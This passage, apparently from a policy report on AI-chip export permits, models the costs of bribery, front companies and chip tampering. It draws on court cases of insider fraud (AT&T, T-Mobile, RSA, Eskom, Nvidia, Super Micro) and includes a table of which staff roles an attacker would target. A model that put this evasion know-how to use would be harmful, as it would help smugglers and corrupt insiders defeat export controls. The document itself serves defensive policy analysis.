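An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Three resellers each gain one unit of value if a scheme holds. An effective effort of *x* makes it hold with probability 1 − e<sup>−*x*</sup>, and each unit of effort costs the resellers 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 respectively. Each reseller adds effort until the marginal gain, e<sup>−*x*</sup>, falls to its unit cost. Working alone, they would stop at probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50%.

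If the scheme depends on total effort, the first reseller does all the work, the others free-ride, and the scheme has a 90% chance of holding. If it depends on the weakest link, the first two resellers have no reason to try harder than the third, and the chance is 50% at best. Adding a fourth reseller with a cost of 0.7 would lower that maximum to 30% but leave the total-effort result at 90%. Varian shows more generally that adding people with different costs tends to make a weakest-link system less reliable and a total-effort system more reliable.

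The market for AI chips looks like a weakest-link system to a front company, which can still buy from one reseller if ten others refuse. The resellers that refuse also lose a sale, which gives them a reason to be less careful next time.

If the seller, the licensing officer and the permit issuer each check the same sale independently, and any of them can refuse it, the front company has to get past the best of the three. This may be less safe than it sounds, because Hirshleifer found that voluntary effort falls furthest short of what the group needs in "best-shot" situations like this one, where the result depends on the best single effort. The seller may leave the hard work to the licensing officer, who may assume that the seller has already done it.

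A recent simulation gives some support for setting a minimum standard. In *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025) simulated 5,000 organisations facing 50 ransomware gangs. The organisations were better off when all had to spend at least 2% of their resources on security each round than when each chose its own level, even though each always chose what was best for itself. Compulsory insurance made almost no difference. The 2% figure has no special meaning for chip resellers, who aren't ransomware victims, but their coordination problem is similar, and a rule that binds the laxest reseller is likely to do more good than another appeal to the most careful ones.

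### Who pays when a check fails

People put more effort into preventing losses they will bear themselves. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) compares banks in different countries. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks became careless. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

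A chip reseller's position is closer to that of the British banks. It earns money on each sale, while most of the harm from a diverted chip falls on other people. A fine can shift some of that loss back to the reseller, but the rule for imposing it matters. Varian finds that in a weakest-link system, making people pay whenever the system fails doesn't generally produce the right amount of effort. A negligence rule can, if a court or regulator sets a standard of care and anyone who falls below it pays for the failure. For resellers, that standard would have to define a proper customer check in enough detail that an investigator could later tell whether the reseller had done it.

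### How large a bribe has to be

The invented example included the bribe in a fixed cost of $3 million, but an official might accept much less. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, studied how pay could keep enforcers honest. A simple condition based on similar reasoning gives the smallest bribe that would tempt someone who cared only about money.

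Suppose an official's job is worth *w* over the rest of a career, and the best alternative is worth *w*<sub>0</sub>. Someone offers the official a bribe *b*. If the official accepts, the employer finds out with probability *p*, and the official loses both the job and the bribe and takes the alternative. If the employer doesn't find out, the official keeps the job and the money.

An honest official gets *w*. A corrupt one can expect (1 − *p*)(*w* + *b*) + *pw*<sub>0</sub>. The second amount is larger when

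*b* > *p*(*w* − *w*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 − *p*)

An insider who is caught might lose a job worth $1 million more than the alternative, for example because it pays $50,000 a year more for 20 years. If the chance of detection is 10%, any bribe above about $111,000 is tempting. That threshold falls to about $10,000 at a 1% chance and rises to $1 million at 50%. If the chips were worth $25,000 each, 10,000 of them would be worth $250 million, more than 2,000 times the $111,000 bribe.

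Criminal penalties raise the smallest bribe that would tempt the official. If detection also brings a penalty, such as prison or a fine, equivalent to losing a further amount *s*, the condition becomes *b* > *p*(*w* − *w*<sub>0</sub> + *s*) / (1 − *p*). With *s* equal to $5 million and the chance of detection still 10%, the minimum rises to about $667,000.

The cost of an attacker's next-best route limits how large a bribe they will pay. For the ring with 20,000 chips, the bribe route was $6.2 million cheaper than the front company. If the whole $3 million fixed cost was the bribe, the signer could demand up to $9.2 million before the ring switched to the front company. The risk of losing a $1 million job premium would deter someone from taking that much only if the chance of detection were above 90%. Stricter checks on front companies can therefore lead to larger offers to the signer, whose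 supervisors should know when those checks change.

To reduce corruption among enforcers, Becker and Stigler proposed either combining higher wages with monitoring or giving enforcers a share of the compensation that victims claim. Policing bribery can help even when some officials remain corrupt. Polinsky and Shavell point out in *Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement* that an offender who bribes an official pays the bribe and also risks a penalty for bribery. Raising either the bribe or the expected penalty can deter the original offence, which here means running chips without permission.

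An honest official may refuse any sum, and one with debts or a grievance may accept less than the formula gives. The formula also doesn't apply to someone who approves a false application because they believe it. That person receives no bribe and doesn't expect to be punished, so higher pay would make little difference.

### Attackers who change routes

The smuggling ring knew what every route would cost, but defenders often have to guess. Böhme and Moore (2010) modelled a defender who has only a rough idea of which attack is cheapest and can wait to see what attackers do before adding more protection. They call this the iterated weakest link, because each time the defender fixes one weak link, the attacker moves to the next.

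When British banks replaced signatures with PINs for card payments, fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected. Criminals switched to using cloned British cards at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection, and to making purchases that didn't require a physical card. The banks hadn't foreseen how quickly this would happen.

Waiting to add some protections can still be sensible. Böhme and Moore simulated a defender facing 25 possible attacks. With moderate uncertainty, a defender who had to choose all protections at the start bought 12 and suffered attacks in 2.4% of rounds. A defender who could add more later began with nine and suffered attacks in 6.1% of rounds, but earned a 52.8% return on security spending, compared with 31.2% for the first defender. When uncertainty was high, the defender who had to choose at the start bought nothing and suffered an attack in every round.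 Böhme and Moore warn that these calculations count only the defender's own losses. A chipmaker might therefore find it profitable to wait for the first big diversion even if the public would prefer it to act sooner.

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) models an attack as a path through a network of steps, each with a cost. A rational attacker seeking a single prize takes the path with the lowest total cost. In one example, a company with a valuable database behind a web server does best to split its budget equally between the two. If it spends everything on the database, the attacker can steal from the web server at no cost.

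Barth and colleagues prove that a defender who gradually moves money towards the steps attackers have used will do almost as well, over enough rounds, as one who knew the whole network from the start and chose the best fixed plan. The proof assumes that no single attack can be catastrophic and that the defender can move money without penalty.

On-chip controls meet neither condition very well. A chipmaker can't recover money spent on circuits it has already manufactured, and changing the design takes years. Procedures are easier to change, since an agency can retrain reviewers or move investigators within months. Whether losing 10,000 chips is catastrophic depends on what the new owner does with them. The defender also has to notice the attack to learn from it, and a successful front company may look exactly like a good customer.

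### When tampering is worth the money

Bribery and deception can be riskier than they look, because every person an attacker approaches may become a witness. In one of Anderson's cases, two men tried to persuade a university student to help them break a bank's secret encryption method, and the student went to the police. If each person approached has a 20% chance of reporting the offer, an attacker who approaches five people has a 67% chance of being reported by at least one. That risk is part of *P*, which may grow quickly for an attacker who has to search for a corrupt official. An engineer altering chips in a private laboratory needs help from fewer strangers, though colleagues could also talk.

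An attacker using a human route may also have to start again, because a bribed signer may change jobs or a regulator may blacklist the front company. In the invented example, the ring might have to pay the full cost of a new front company every year, but it would alter each chip only once. For 200 chips, altering them costs $5.1 million and a front company costs $2.4 million a year, so tampering is cheaper by the third year. For 10,000 chips, tampering would take more than 16 years to become cheaper, and the chips would be obsolete by then. Short-lived permits therefore discourage human routes most when the cluster is small.

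A government may care less about money than about losing a well-placed spy, causing a diplomatic crisis or revealing which chips it has. It may also be able to protect its agents from prosecution, which would reduce the expected penalty. These considerations don't all favour the same route, and a price in dollars can hide them. Barth and colleagues give an example in which a defender plans for an attacker who wants the largest profit, but the real attacker wants the highest return on each dollar. The defender's plan leaves one target completely undefended.

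The best argument for attacking the hardware is that the attacker can keep the method secret. Anderson imagines an American intelligence agency that discovers a flaw in Windows. The agency could report the flaw and protect 250 million Americans, or keep quiet and use it to spy on 500 million Europeans and Japanese. A government that found a way to unlock AI chips would have a similar reason to tell nobody, and might use the method for years.

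The chipmaker might not find the same flaw. In Anderson's example, a product has a million bugs, each of which appears on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year can expect to find one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours would find about 10,000, but would have only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which doesn't follow from the other figures.)

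Secrecy also made spying much harder to detect than theft in Anderson's study of banks. Victims noticed missing money and went to court, but a government that had secretly broken a bank's encryption would probably have read the messages and left the money alone.

### The missing prices

Permit schemes for AI chips are still proposals, so nobody knows how large a bribe a permit signer would demand or how often supervisors would catch a signer who took one. Court records from other industries show the size of some bribes, and smugglers' mark-ups show roughly what diversion costs. The expected penalty is harder to measure because it depends on the unknown number of attackers who got away.

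Without measured costs, the model can't show whether an attacker is more likely to use a front company or a bribed signer. In the invented example, the front company costs $12.2 million and the bribed signer $15.5 million, and a modest error in any of several figures would reverse their order. Altering 10,000 chips by hand costs far more than either. That would still be true if tampering cost a third of the assumed amount and the other two routes cost three times as much, but not if the errors were fivefold.

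For a large cluster, the most useful figure to find out is the cost of altering each additional chip once engineers know how. If that cost fell from $20,000 to about $1,100 and the other figures stayed the same, the ring would start tampering.

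## Staff who are bribed, deceived or careless with unlocking codes and keys

Several industries already sell devices that stay locked until an employee authorizes unlocking them. Court records show that some criminals paid employees for this authorization, often very little. Others got it for free with a convincing email or phone call. In 2021 Nvidia accidentally removed one of its own locks.

### Bribes at AT&T and C&M Software

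American phone companies used to sell phones below cost or in instalments, and locked each phone to their own network until the customer had paid. At AT&T, call-centre employees could unlock a phone by entering its IMEI, the number that identifies a handset. Muhammad Fahd paid them to unlock phones that didn't qualify.

Fahd began in mid-2012 by contacting a call-centre employee in Bothell, Washington, through Facebook, according to the US Department of Justice's *Fraudster Sentenced to Prison for Long Running Phone Unlocking Scheme*. He called himself Frank Zhang, offered the employee large sums to unlock phones secretly, and asked the employee to recruit colleagues. He told his recruits to set up fake businesses, open bank accounts for them, and write an invoice for every payment, so that the bribes would look like ordinary income.

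AT&T's forensic analysis found that the scheme had unlocked 1,900,033 phones. Customers who stopped paying for them cost the company $201,497,430.94, or about $106 a phone. According to the US Department of Justice's *Leader of Conspiracy to Illegally Unlock Cell Phones for Profit Extradited* (2019), Fahd allegedly paid one insider $428,500 over five years, which is about 23 cents for each phone the scheme unlocked. He bribed other employees too, but even ten bribes of that size would have come to only $2.26 a phone.

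In spring 2013 AT&T introduced a new unlocking system that made it harder for the bribed employees to unlock phones. Fahd hired a software developer, and the employees supplied confidential details of the new system and installed malware that collected their colleagues' logins. The developer used this information to write a tool that let Fahd unlock phones from Pakistan. When AT&T fired some of the employees, those who remained helped him install more tools for remote access. At first Fahd needed an employee to process each batch of phones, but later he needed only someone to keep his software running.

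AT&T's engineers detected the scheme because an unusual number of unlocks came from Bothell. The 1.9 million unlocks averaged about 1,000 a day over five years. The Record's *Man who bribed AT&T employees to install malware on the company's network* describes an internal investigation in 2015, about three years into the scheme, after which AT&T fired and sued several employees. The judge who sentenced Fahd to 12 years in prison in 2021 noted that Fahd had continued the scheme even after he knew that the authorities were investigating him.

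In Brazil, a much smaller bribe led to the theft of roughly 800 million reais ($140 million) from six institutions in one night. The hackers used the login of an IT worker at C&M Software, which connects financial institutions to PIX, the central bank's instant payment system. In March 2025 a stranger approached the worker outside a bar in São Paulo and knew his job in detail, according to the security company Bitdefender. The worker had recently moved into a junior development role. He allegedly sold his login for 5,000 reais (about $900) and later accepted another 10,000 to do technical work for the hackers, CyberInsider reported.

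They therefore stole about 53,000 reais for every real they paid him. Other reports put the theft at about $100 million, but São Paulo police said one institution alone lost that much, according to an Associated Press story reposted in MalwareTips' *Police in Brazil Arrest a Suspect Over $100M Banking Hack*. Investigators quickly froze around half the money. Bitdefender reported that the central bank suspended access to C&M's platform. Police arrested the worker in early July. The account of the bribe comes from the police, who say he confessed.

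An employee who sells a login may not know how much it is worth to the buyer. The $2,700 paid in São Paulo is well below the smallest bribe in the bribery condition, about $10,000, though a junior employee probably has less to lose. An employer can't assume that a login to an expensive system will be expensive to buy.

### Deception at T-Mobile and RSA

Argishti Khudaverdyan also ran a phone-unlocking business, but he mostly tricked employees instead of paying them. From 2014 to 2019 he unlocked phones on T-Mobile, Sprint, AT&T and other networks. He also removed the blocks that carriers put on lost and stolen phones. He advertised through brokers, emails and websites, and falsely called his unlocks "official".

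The IRS's *Former owner of T-Mobile retail store in Eagle Rock found guilty* (2022) explains how the store's former owner got into T-Mobile's systems. He sent employees phishing emails, which imitate a trusted sender, and recorded the passwords they typed in. Associates in overseas call centres supplied more logins. He used these to look up the personal details of higher-ranking employees, then called the IT help desk and had those employees' passwords reset. With a senior employee's account, he could unlock phones himself.

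Khudaverdyan and his associates stole the credentials of more than 50 employees, unlocked or unblocked hundreds of thousands of phones, and took in more than $25 million. He also part-owned a T-Mobile shop in Los Angeles for six months in 2017. T-Mobile ended the shop's contract that June because of his suspicious computer behaviour and links to illegal unlocking, but he was able to continue for another two years because his access depended on other people's passwords. A judge sentenced him to 10 years in prison and ordered him to pay $28,473,535 in restitution, according to the IRS's *Former mobile phone store owner sentenced to 10 years in federal prison* (2022).

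The help desk contributed to the fraud by resetting passwords. So even if a company carefully vets everyone who can approve an unlock, it may still be vulnerable to a mistake by someone who can't approve unlocks but can let a caller into an approver's account.

In 2011, attackers used a phishing email to reach secrets kept by RSA, an American security company. RSA's SecurID tokens are small devices that display a new number every minute. Each token contains a secret called a seed, and the customer's server has a copy, so both can calculate the same number at the same time. Employees type the number when logging in to prove that they have the token. Anyone who steals the seed can calculate the number without the token.

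RSA published an account of the attack that April. Over two days, the attackers had sent emails with the subject "2011 Recruitment Plan" to two small groups of employees, none of them especially senior. The company's filter put the message in the junk folder, but one employee took it out and opened the attached spreadsheet, which exploited a previously unknown flaw in Adobe Flash. From that computer the attackers moved on to accounts with more access. RSA's security staff noticed them during the attack, but too late to stop them from taking data.

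At first RSA said only that the intruders had taken information related to SecurID. In June 2011 it confirmed that someone had used the stolen information in an attack on the defence company Lockheed Martin, and it offered to replace customers' tokens, of which about 40 million were in use. RSA's parent company, EMC, recorded a $66 million charge for dealing with the breach. Ten years later, former employees told Wired magazine that the intruders had reached the company's store of seeds.

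A chip-permit scheme could avoid one of RSA's weaknesses. SecurID needed a copy of each seed on a server, whereas a chip can check a permit's signature with a public key that is useless to a forger. The issuer would still have to guard its signing key, perhaps by splitting it between several people. If a thief stole that key, recovery could be even harder than it was for RSA. If the chips stored the matching public key in memory that nobody could change, and had no spare key, the issuer might have to replace them, and they cost far more than SecurID tokens.

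### Illegal electricity tokens in South Africa

South Africa's state-owned electricity company, Eskom, has for years run a system that closely resembles offline licensing. Millions of its customers have prepaid meters. They buy a 20-digit code, called a token, and type it into the meter, which then supplies the electricity they paid for. When the credit runs out, the meter cuts off the power until they enter another token.

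MyBroadband's *Eskom prepaid electricity system breached* (2024) quotes Eskom's explanation of how its prepaid tokens work. A central server generates and encrypts each token, and an authorised seller passes it to the customer. The meter decodes the token and rejects it if the information doesn't match. It can do this without a live connection, like a chip under offline licensing. The main cryptographic difference from such a chip is that the meters rely on shared secret keys, as SecurID did.

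Eskom introduced the online vending system in 2008 to stop an earlier fraud, which South Africans call "ghost vending". Sellers had previously produced tokens on offline machines, and criminals who obtained lost or stolen machines could sell electricity without paying Eskom. Under the new system, a seller had to connect to Eskom's server and prove its identity before the server would issue a token. This made stolen machines much less useful, but anyone who controlled the central system could now produce tokens for customers across the country.

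The Hawks, a South African police unit that investigates serious crime, alerted Eskom to illegal tokens. A forensic investigation then found that someone had used the vending system to generate them in bulk. Eskom's *Integrated report 2025* (2025) says that this "would only have been possible with collusion between Eskom staff" and outsiders. Eskom has not published the size of any bribes. It relied on one outside company for the system's software and hardware. That company also distributed tokens, so it may have had a conflict of interest.

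Eskom was already changing the keys in its meters for a reason unrelated to the fraud. The meters identified tokens by a count of minutes starting in 1993, and the count would reach its limit in November 2024. Customers had to enter special codes to reset the count and give their meters a new key. By the deadline, Eskom had recoded 7.2 million meters.

The project exposed about 2.2 million customers who were not buying electricity from Eskom because they used illegal tokens or had tampered with their meters. Eskom calls them "zero buyers", and it reduced their number by almost 900,000 in the year to March 2025. A permit scheme could use renewals in the same way. If nobody had requested a permit for a registered chip in months, an investigator would have reason to ask where it was and whether it was still running.

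But the new keys did not stop the fraud, because criminals had also produced tokens for meters that already had them. Changing a key shuts out someone who stole the old one, but not someone who can tell the issuing system what to produce, since the system uses whichever key is current.

Nobody knows how much the illegal tokens cost Eskom. It lost 13.1 terawatt-hours to electricity theft in its latest financial year, or R29 billion in unbilled revenue (McLeod, 2026, *The R45-billion missing from Eskom's income statement*), but that total also includes illegal connections and meter tampering. *Eskom's R30bn profit can't outrun R6bn electricity theft* (Mawson, 2026) puts the same losses at R6.6 billion, which appears to be the cost of producing the electricity rather than the price customers would have paid.

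In January 2026 Eskom said that it had reduced vending fraud to "very low levels". But in its accounts for the year to March 2026, it said that it can't reliably measure its exposure to illegal tokens, because it doesn't know how many criminals created or how many customers have already used. These statements could both be true, because Eskom may have brought new tokens under control while old ones remain unused. It has been looking for a way to block previously generated tokens for 600 kilowatt-hours each, which would be worth about R1,330 apiece at the average price implied by McLeod's figures.

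If chip permits worked whenever the chip's owner chose to load them, a corrupt employee could issue several years' worth in an afternoon, and the owner could keep using them after the employee was caught. Petrie's embedded off-switch would prevent this because the chip's owner can't save permits for later. A simpler design would need permits that expire and a clock in the chip that the owner couldn't turn back.

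Eskom's main long-term remedy is smart meters, which send back data that can help it spot illegal tokens. It planned to install 800,000 in its latest financial year but missed the target by 24%. Responding to the computer fraud this way has required thousands of visits to people's homes, and installation teams have faced intimidation, violence and repeated work stoppages.

Punishing the insiders has also been slow. By January 2026 Eskom had dismissed some of the employees involved and referred parts of the case to the authorities. In its latest financial year, it began only 11.61% of all its forensic investigations within 60 days, against a target of 80%. An employee considering a bribe might reasonably expect any punishment to take a long time.

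### Nvidia's accidental removal of its mining limit

Nvidia has already tried to restrict how people use its graphics chips. In early 2021 cryptocurrency miners were buying many of the cards that it made for video games. When it launched the GeForce RTX 3060 that February, it included a limit that detected Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. A spokesman said that a secure handshake between the chip, its firmware and the driver would prevent anyone from removing the limit. (A driver is the software that a computer uses to control the card.)

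Less than three weeks later, Nvidia released a test version of the driver that removed the limit. Journalists and miners discovered this by running the driver. Nvidia explained that it had inadvertently included code meant for internal use in a driver for developers, and that this code turned off the limit in some configurations. It withdrew the driver, but people had already made copies, which continued to work on their cards. Nvidia did not say how many cards this affected.

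Nobody had bribed or deceived an employee. The handshake was supposed to block software that didn't come from Nvidia, and this software did. A chip's permit check could fail in the same way. Engineers need to run chips without permits during development and repair, so they will probably have firmware that skips the check. If they release it by mistake with a valid signature, every compatible chip will accept it.

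Nvidia began selling cards with a revised limit in May 2021, and the leaked driver did not unlock them. Outside programmers later got round the limit by technical means. One mining program recovered about 70% of the normal speed that August, and another recovered all of it in May 2022, more than a year after Nvidia's own mistake had defeated the original version. The comparison is a little unfair to chip permits, because Nvidia was protecting the supply of cards for gamers and might take more care over a release that could affect national security.

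Nvidia also lost control of some signing keys. In February 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ stole internal data and threatened to publish it unless the company removed the mining limit. The files it leaked included two certificates Nvidia had used to sign Windows software. Both had expired, but Windows could still accept drivers signed with them, and criminals soon used them to disguise malware. Nvidia's chips use different keys to check their firmware, but the theft is still a reason to ask how the company would store keys for AI chip permits and whether chips would continue to trust retired keys.

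### The same jobs in a chip scheme

A permit scheme for AI chips would need people to do similar jobs. Some might work for Nvidia and others for a regulator, but an attacker would care about what each person could authorise.

| Job | Closest cases | What an attacker would want | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence desk | AT&T | Approval for chips that don't qualify | One reviewer or office approves unusually many chips |
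| Administrators of the issuing system | Eskom, C&M Software | Permits that bypass the licence desk | Permits with no matching application |
| Key custodians | RSA | The signing key, or a way to copy it | A chip uses a permit that the issuer never recorded |
| Firmware release engineers | Nvidia | A signed update that skips the permit check | Customers find that chips work without permits |
| Customer support | T-Mobile | A password reset or an emergency permit | A reset followed by a large approval |

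The key custodians would have the most powerful secret, but they might not be the easiest people to target. There would be few of them, and the issuer could keep the key in specialised hardware that never reveals it. An administrator could add 10,000 chips to the approved list without seeing the key, because software would sign the chips' permits automatically.

Licence reviewers would be more numerous and easier to identify. The C&M worker's recruiters already knew what he did, and people who work in export licensing may describe their jobs on LinkedIn. But an approval leaves a record with the reviewer's name on it, which an investigator could check later. That would deter some reviewers from taking bribes, though it would help less if an attacker had stolen the reviewer's password.

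Customer support would be hard to protect because its staff are supposed to help people who can't get in. Suppose a data centre has lost power and replaced some damaged chips, and its manager calls to say that a training run costing millions of dollars can't restart without new permits. Most such calls would be honest, so asking for more proof every time would annoy good customers, but a support engineer who didn't ask might eventually help someone like Khudaverdyan.

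An attacker would have to corrupt or deceive a release engineer only once, because one bad firmware update could unlock every chip of the same design, whereas a bribed reviewer's approval covers only a certain group of chips. The update would be harder to hide, though, because anyone with a compatible chip could find out that it no longer needed permits. Miners similarly found that a driver had removed the RTX 3060's mining limit. An attacker who wanted the bypass to stay secret for long would probably prefer a quiet entry in the issuer's database.

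### How chips differ from phones and meters

AI chips are worth far more than phones. A single customer might order 8,000 chips, which at $25,000 each would be worth about as much as AT&T lost on 1.9 million phones. An attacker could therefore offer a much larger bribe for a single approval than Fahd paid for years of work. A foreign government could also appeal to an employee's patriotism or threaten their relatives.

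The small number of large buyers could make fraud easier to prevent. Staff at a licence desk might deal with a few hundred cloud companies and get to know most of them, whereas AT&T's staff could not have known every customer who wanted to unlock a phone. Licensing staff could also visit a new data centre before approving 8,000 chips, which would be far too much effort to prevent a $106 loss on a phone.

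However, fraud by a chip reviewer would be harder to detect by volume. Fahd had to unlock so many phones that the total looked odd, while a corrupt reviewer might need to approve only one false application a year, which would not stand out among other approvals. Phone unlockers also had to find customers, so both Fahd and Khudaverdyan had links to public websites that investigators could follow, whereas a chip smuggler with one wealthy buyer would not have to advertise.

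The phone companies and banks also had a financial reason to investigate, because they were losing money. A chipmaker loses nothing when a smuggled chip gets a permit, because it has already sold the chip. Its accounts and the regulator's would both look normal. Even a direct loss doesn't always alert a company. Eskom was losing billions of rand a year to theft of all kinds, but it learned of the illegal tokens from the police.

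Time limits are an advantage of chip permits. An unlocked phone stays unlocked, so AT&T could not undo the damage by firing the employees responsible. A permit issuer that discovered a front company could refuse its next permit. If permits lasted a month and the issuer had sent none in advance, the attacker would have at most a month of computing time left after the discovery. The issuer could not undo what the attacker had already done with the chips, whereas investigators in Brazil regained control of about half the stolen money.

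Court cases also give a biased sample of fraud. Fahd and Khudaverdyan ran large businesses for years and left many witnesses, so the authorities were more likely to catch them than someone who bribed one employee once. The cases show that attackers can buy or trick their way past a lock for a small fraction of the value it protects, but not how often employees refuse, because an employee who ignores a message from someone like "Frank Zhang" rarely appears in a court record.

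## False buyers and the diversion of chips

The chips that smugglers want work for anyone who has them, so smugglers have had little reason to bribe anyone for a key. They need a company that can buy the chips and a believable account of where the chips will go. US prosecutors have described several such arrangements since 2025. The largest involves about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro, a Californian company that builds them with Nvidia's chips.

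### From order to resale

A front company can be based in the United States. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes Janford Realtor, a Florida firm that never did any real estate business. The four defendants, two of whom owned the firm, allegedly used it to buy Nvidia chips. They allegedly shipped 400 A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand before investigators stopped two further shipments.

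The buyer usually has to sign a statement about who will use the chips. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, an American, Tommy Shad English, ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023, supposedly for a company in Thailand. He certified that they were not going to China; exporting 600 of them there would have required a licence. When one of his alleged partners told him a few months earlier that a seller wanted details of the company's customers and revenue, English replied, "I fake these weeks ago."

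That order failed after English asked the seller to copy his partners into an email about its compliance review. The seller noticed that one partner's company was in China and that nobody from the Thai company was on the email. The chipmaker then tried to verify the Thai customer and couldn't. English had already paid more than $20 million. A second order, which he placed in the name of another Thai company, also failed. If the allegations are true, checks by the seller and the chipmaker prevented the sale of 1,250 servers.

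When a sale does go through, the servers often travel through a third country under a false description. Malaysia has required permits for shipping American AI chips since 2025. In June 2026 its customs officers seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport that had been declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a similar seizure in October of servers declared as "electric components". Both shipments were bound for another Asian destination. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) reports that Chinese sellers have told journalists about simpler disguises, such as labelling the boxes as tea or toys.

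Customs records suggest that officers miss most of this traffic. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain why China's figure is higher. Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips that America restricts, so an importer could declare them honestly in China after an exporter had lied about them in Malaysia. Two countries' trade figures can also disagree for innocent reasons, for example when goods pass through a third place on the way.

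Restricted chips are fairly easy to find in China. CNAS found 132 listings for them in a search of three online marketplaces. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the AI research institute Epoch AI, puts resale prices at perhaps 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges. For a $25,000 chip, that would be an extra $12,500 to $25,000. Because the mark-up includes profit, it is an upper limit on the average cost of diversion. The $20,000 that the hypothetical smuggling ring would have spent on altering each chip also seems less prohibitive, because some Chinese buyers already pay about that much extra for a chip that needs no alteration.

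Smugglers' profits are large compared with the money spent on stopping them. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million from just three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all US export controls.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw had co-founded Super Micro and was a senior vice president and board member. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer". The indictment does not name Super Micro, but the company confirmed its connection with all three men in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). It also noted that it was not a defendant.

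The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang, working with brokers who had customers in China, told executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. In the prosecutors' account, which identifies the company only as Company-1, Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, though nobody involved had a licence to export them there.

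Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers it ordered at the defendants' direction ended up in China, but they do not allege that all $2.5 billion worth did. They give a dollar figure for the diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million of American-assembled servers allegedly went to China.

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious and, as the orders grew, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, managed what auditors could see, and helped produce false leases suggesting Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

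Company-1 also needed servers to show visitors, because the real ones were gone. The conspirators allegedly put thousands of dummies, non-working copies of Super Micro's machines, in rented warehouses. Super Micro's auditors visited one of the warehouses in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and another broker allegedly reused some of the dummies, and surveillance cameras filmed them at work. They used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, attached these to the dummies and their boxes, and repacked everything.

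In December 2024, The Information described smugglers who copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and stuck them on other servers before an inspection. The policy researcher Gregory Allen cited the report in written testimony to a House committee in 2025. Anyone planning the August 2025 audit could have read about this method beforehand. An inspector at that audit who had switched on a random selection of the machines would presumably have found that they did nothing.

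In the invented smuggling example, using a front company and corrupting an insider were separate routes with separate prices. Prosecutors in this case describe a combination of the two, in which the insiders helped direct the front company's orders and the front company gave them a customer to defend to their colleagues. They also say the aim was to "drive sales and generate revenues". A server salesperson may help a very large customer get past the compliance department without a bribe.

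### Pleas and company investigations

On 8 October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). He did so under a deal with prosecutors, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

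Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and Sun's plea doesn't prove anything about him. Liaw's trial has been moved from November 2026 to March 2027. *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that his lawyer expected the company's response to a grand jury to produce documents that might help the defence. Chang has not appeared in court. The allegations about lifted holds, the friendly auditor and the false leases mostly concern Liaw and Chang, so they remain untested in court.

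Super Micro regards itself as a victim. In August 2026 its independent directors reported finding no evidence that current senior managers had known of the alleged scheme. The company also dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies. An internal investigation in 2024 had examined 11 export transactions and found no sign of diversion (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). If the indictment is right, the scheme was already running by then. Authorities in Taiwan have separately been investigating some of the company's sales.

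### How many chips have reached China

There are only estimates of how many chips have been smuggled. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an estimate of over 450,000 for 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates 466,000, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 211,000 and about 1.09 million. Many of these were newer, faster models, so Epoch AI puts their combined computing power at that of about 660,000 H100s, which would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

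Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways and combines the results. One way starts from the chips that prosecutors and journalists believe smugglers have diverted, about 157,000 in all. It reduces that number because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have arrived. Then it divides by the share of smuggling that comes to light:

total smuggled = (alleged chips × share that really reached China) / share detected

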